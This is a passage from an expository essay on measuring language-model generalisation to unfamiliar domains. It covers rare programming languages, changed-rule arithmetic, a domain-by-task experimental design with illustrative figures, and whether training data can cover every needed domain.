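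Much of the agents' success on Brainfuck and Befunge-98 came from translation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. In one case, Claude's handwritten 1,884-byte program failed, so it wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Claude. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python, so the benefit came from working in a familiar language.

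Brainfuck is therefore a poor test of an unfamiliar domain under the condition on translation, unless the rules forbid generators. The translation was not easy for every model, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems on its own, 12 with written advice to build a generator, and 64 with a library of useful Python code. The smaller Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library. Finding a way to turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one is a useful form of generalization, but it is a different ability from working in the new language itself.

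Rarity and difficulty are also hard to separate in these languages. Haiku solved 81% of the problems in Whitespace and 5% in Brainfuck, although Brainfuck has sixteen times as many tagged projects. Brainfuck's inventor deliberately made it awkward, and people find it hard too. Neither study reports how well programmers do after reading the same documentation, so one cannot tell how much of the gap between Python and handwritten Brainfuck comes from missing training data.

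Talkie's poor results in Python avoid this particular problem, because Python is an easy language for models that have trained on it.

### Familiar text under changed rules

A researcher can also keep the language familiar and change the rules of the task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues gave models ordinary tasks with one assumption altered, such as addition in base nine instead of base ten. In base nine, 27 + 35 is 63, because seven plus five leaves three and carries one nine. Models from that time did better than chance under the changed rules but consistently worse than under the usual ones.

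Arithmetic in a base other than ten has a matched version in base ten and answers that are easy to check. A separate question can also test whether a model has understood the new rule. But the text is still familiar, because "27 + 35" looks the same in both bases and only the correct answer changes. The distribution of answers given the text, P(Y | X), changes while the distribution of the text, P(X), stays almost the same, so this is a new task in a familiar domain. A model can also solve it by converting the numbers to base ten, adding them and converting the result back.

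When a benchmark changes familiar rules, for example by asking for arithmetic in a base other than ten, a model may score low because it has seen so much base-ten arithmetic that it gives the base-ten answer. A tweet in an unfamiliar style need not cause this kind of error, so results on changed rules do not predict how well a model would understand the tweet.

### Crossing the domain with the task

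Changing the rules varies the task, while disguising a puzzle mainly varies the text. A researcher can separate the two effects by testing a familiar task and a new task on both a familiar text domain and a new one. The ferry logbook would be the new domain, and ordinary reviews of ferry crossings the familiar one. The familiar task would be to judge whether the writer was pleased. The new task would be to decide whether the crossing qualifies for a refund under invented rules, which the prompt states in full.

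The researcher needs two copies of an open model, because the logbook may be harder to understand than ordinary reviews even for a model trained on a lot of it. The exposed copy is pretrained further on a large amount of unlabelled logbook text, without the test entries or the explanation of the conventions. The unexposed copy is pretrained further on the same amount of ordinary reviews. The following accuracies, in percent, are invented to show the calculation.

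| Task and domain | Unexposed copy | Exposed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, reviews | 92 | 91 |
| Sentiment, logbook | 71 | 84 |
| Refund, reviews | 80 | 79 |
| Refund, logbook | 52 | 70 |

For each task, the cost of an unfamiliar domain is

cost = (U_reviews − U_logbook) − (E_reviews − E_logbook),

where U is the accuracy of the unexposed copy and E that of the exposed copy. For sentiment, the unexposed copy loses 21 points on the logbook and the exposed copy loses 7. The logbook is therefore about 7 points harder even for a model that has trained on it, and unfamiliarity costs the other 14. For refunds, the losses are 28 and 9 points, so unfamiliarity costs 19.

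The drops of 14 and 19 points are only weak evidence that an unfamiliar domain does more harm when the task is also new. With 500 test items in each cell and independent errors, the standard error is about 3 points for the 14-point drop and 5 points for the difference between the two drops. The difference also depends on the scale. After the logit transformation used for effective robustness, the drops are 0.89 for sentiment and 0.83 for refunds, so the drop for refunds is no longer larger.

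The calculation resembles the target drop of Calderon and colleagues, except that the pretraining changes instead of the labelled examples. It assumes that the logbook would be equally hard for both copies if they had the same exposure, and that the exposed copy learns nothing directly about the labels from the extra text. For example, if crews often wrote "a poor crossing" in the unlabelled entries, the exposed copy would learn the task along with the domain.

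Outsiders cannot give a closed model extra pretraining, but they could use people as the comparison instead, as Khouja and colleagues did with their six puzzles. People who have practised with the logbook would show how hard it is once familiar, although people and models may not find the same things hard.

### If every useful task can be brought into distribution

This effort may seem pointless if developers can simply train models on whatever people need, which Spiesberger and colleagues call a fundamental objection to their own work. A company that wants a model to understand tweets can add tweets to its training data. If enough people needed Kalamang or Brainfuck, developers could add those too. Users benefit whether the model generalized to the domain or was trained on it, so they have no reason to care which happened.

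Considerable evidence supports the objection. Marosi and Antal found that a model whose training data lacks a domain can recover much of the missing skill from a small amount of text. GPT-5.4's results in the rare languages also show that tools can make up for missing practice. And unfamiliar domains may lower average performance only slightly. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of a model's use moves to newly created domains each year and that developers need a year to add them to the training data. At any time, about 5% of use would then be in domains missing from the training data. Even if accuracy there were 20 points lower, overall accuracy would fall by only one point.

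The burden would fall on the people who work in those domains, however, and some domains would never enter the training data. Sharma and colleagues mention companies' internal programming languages and private configuration files. Medical notes and confidential correspondence are other examples. A company could fine-tune a model on its own data, but only if it had enough data and the means to do so. For a very small language, the text may not exist. Nobody can collect examples of a domain that does not exist yet, such as the slang of a future website or reports of a new kind of accident.

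So the disagreement is partly about how often new domains appear, how quickly developers can cover them, and how much harm errors do in the meantime. A year's delay could matter a great deal for emergency messages and hardly at all for film reviews.

Spiesberger and colleagues accept that the objection is valid, but they reply that developers who train on everything should make clear that they have given up the usual separation of training and test data. In ordinary machine learning, a developer chooses the model f with the lowest average loss on n training examples,

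(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures the error on one example. The average loss on a test estimates how well f will do on new data from the same source, provided that the test items played no part in choosing f. If the training data contains equivalents of the test items, or the developer chose the data mixture by its effect on the test, this guarantee no longer holds.

The score may still be useful to someone whose data resembles the test data. A developer could report that a sentiment classifier reached 90% on tweets, that its pretraining data contained millions of tweets, and that it was also trained on labelled ones. A bus company that wants to sort complaints on Twitter could then reasonably rely on the 90%, while the ferry company would know to test the classifier on its own logbook.
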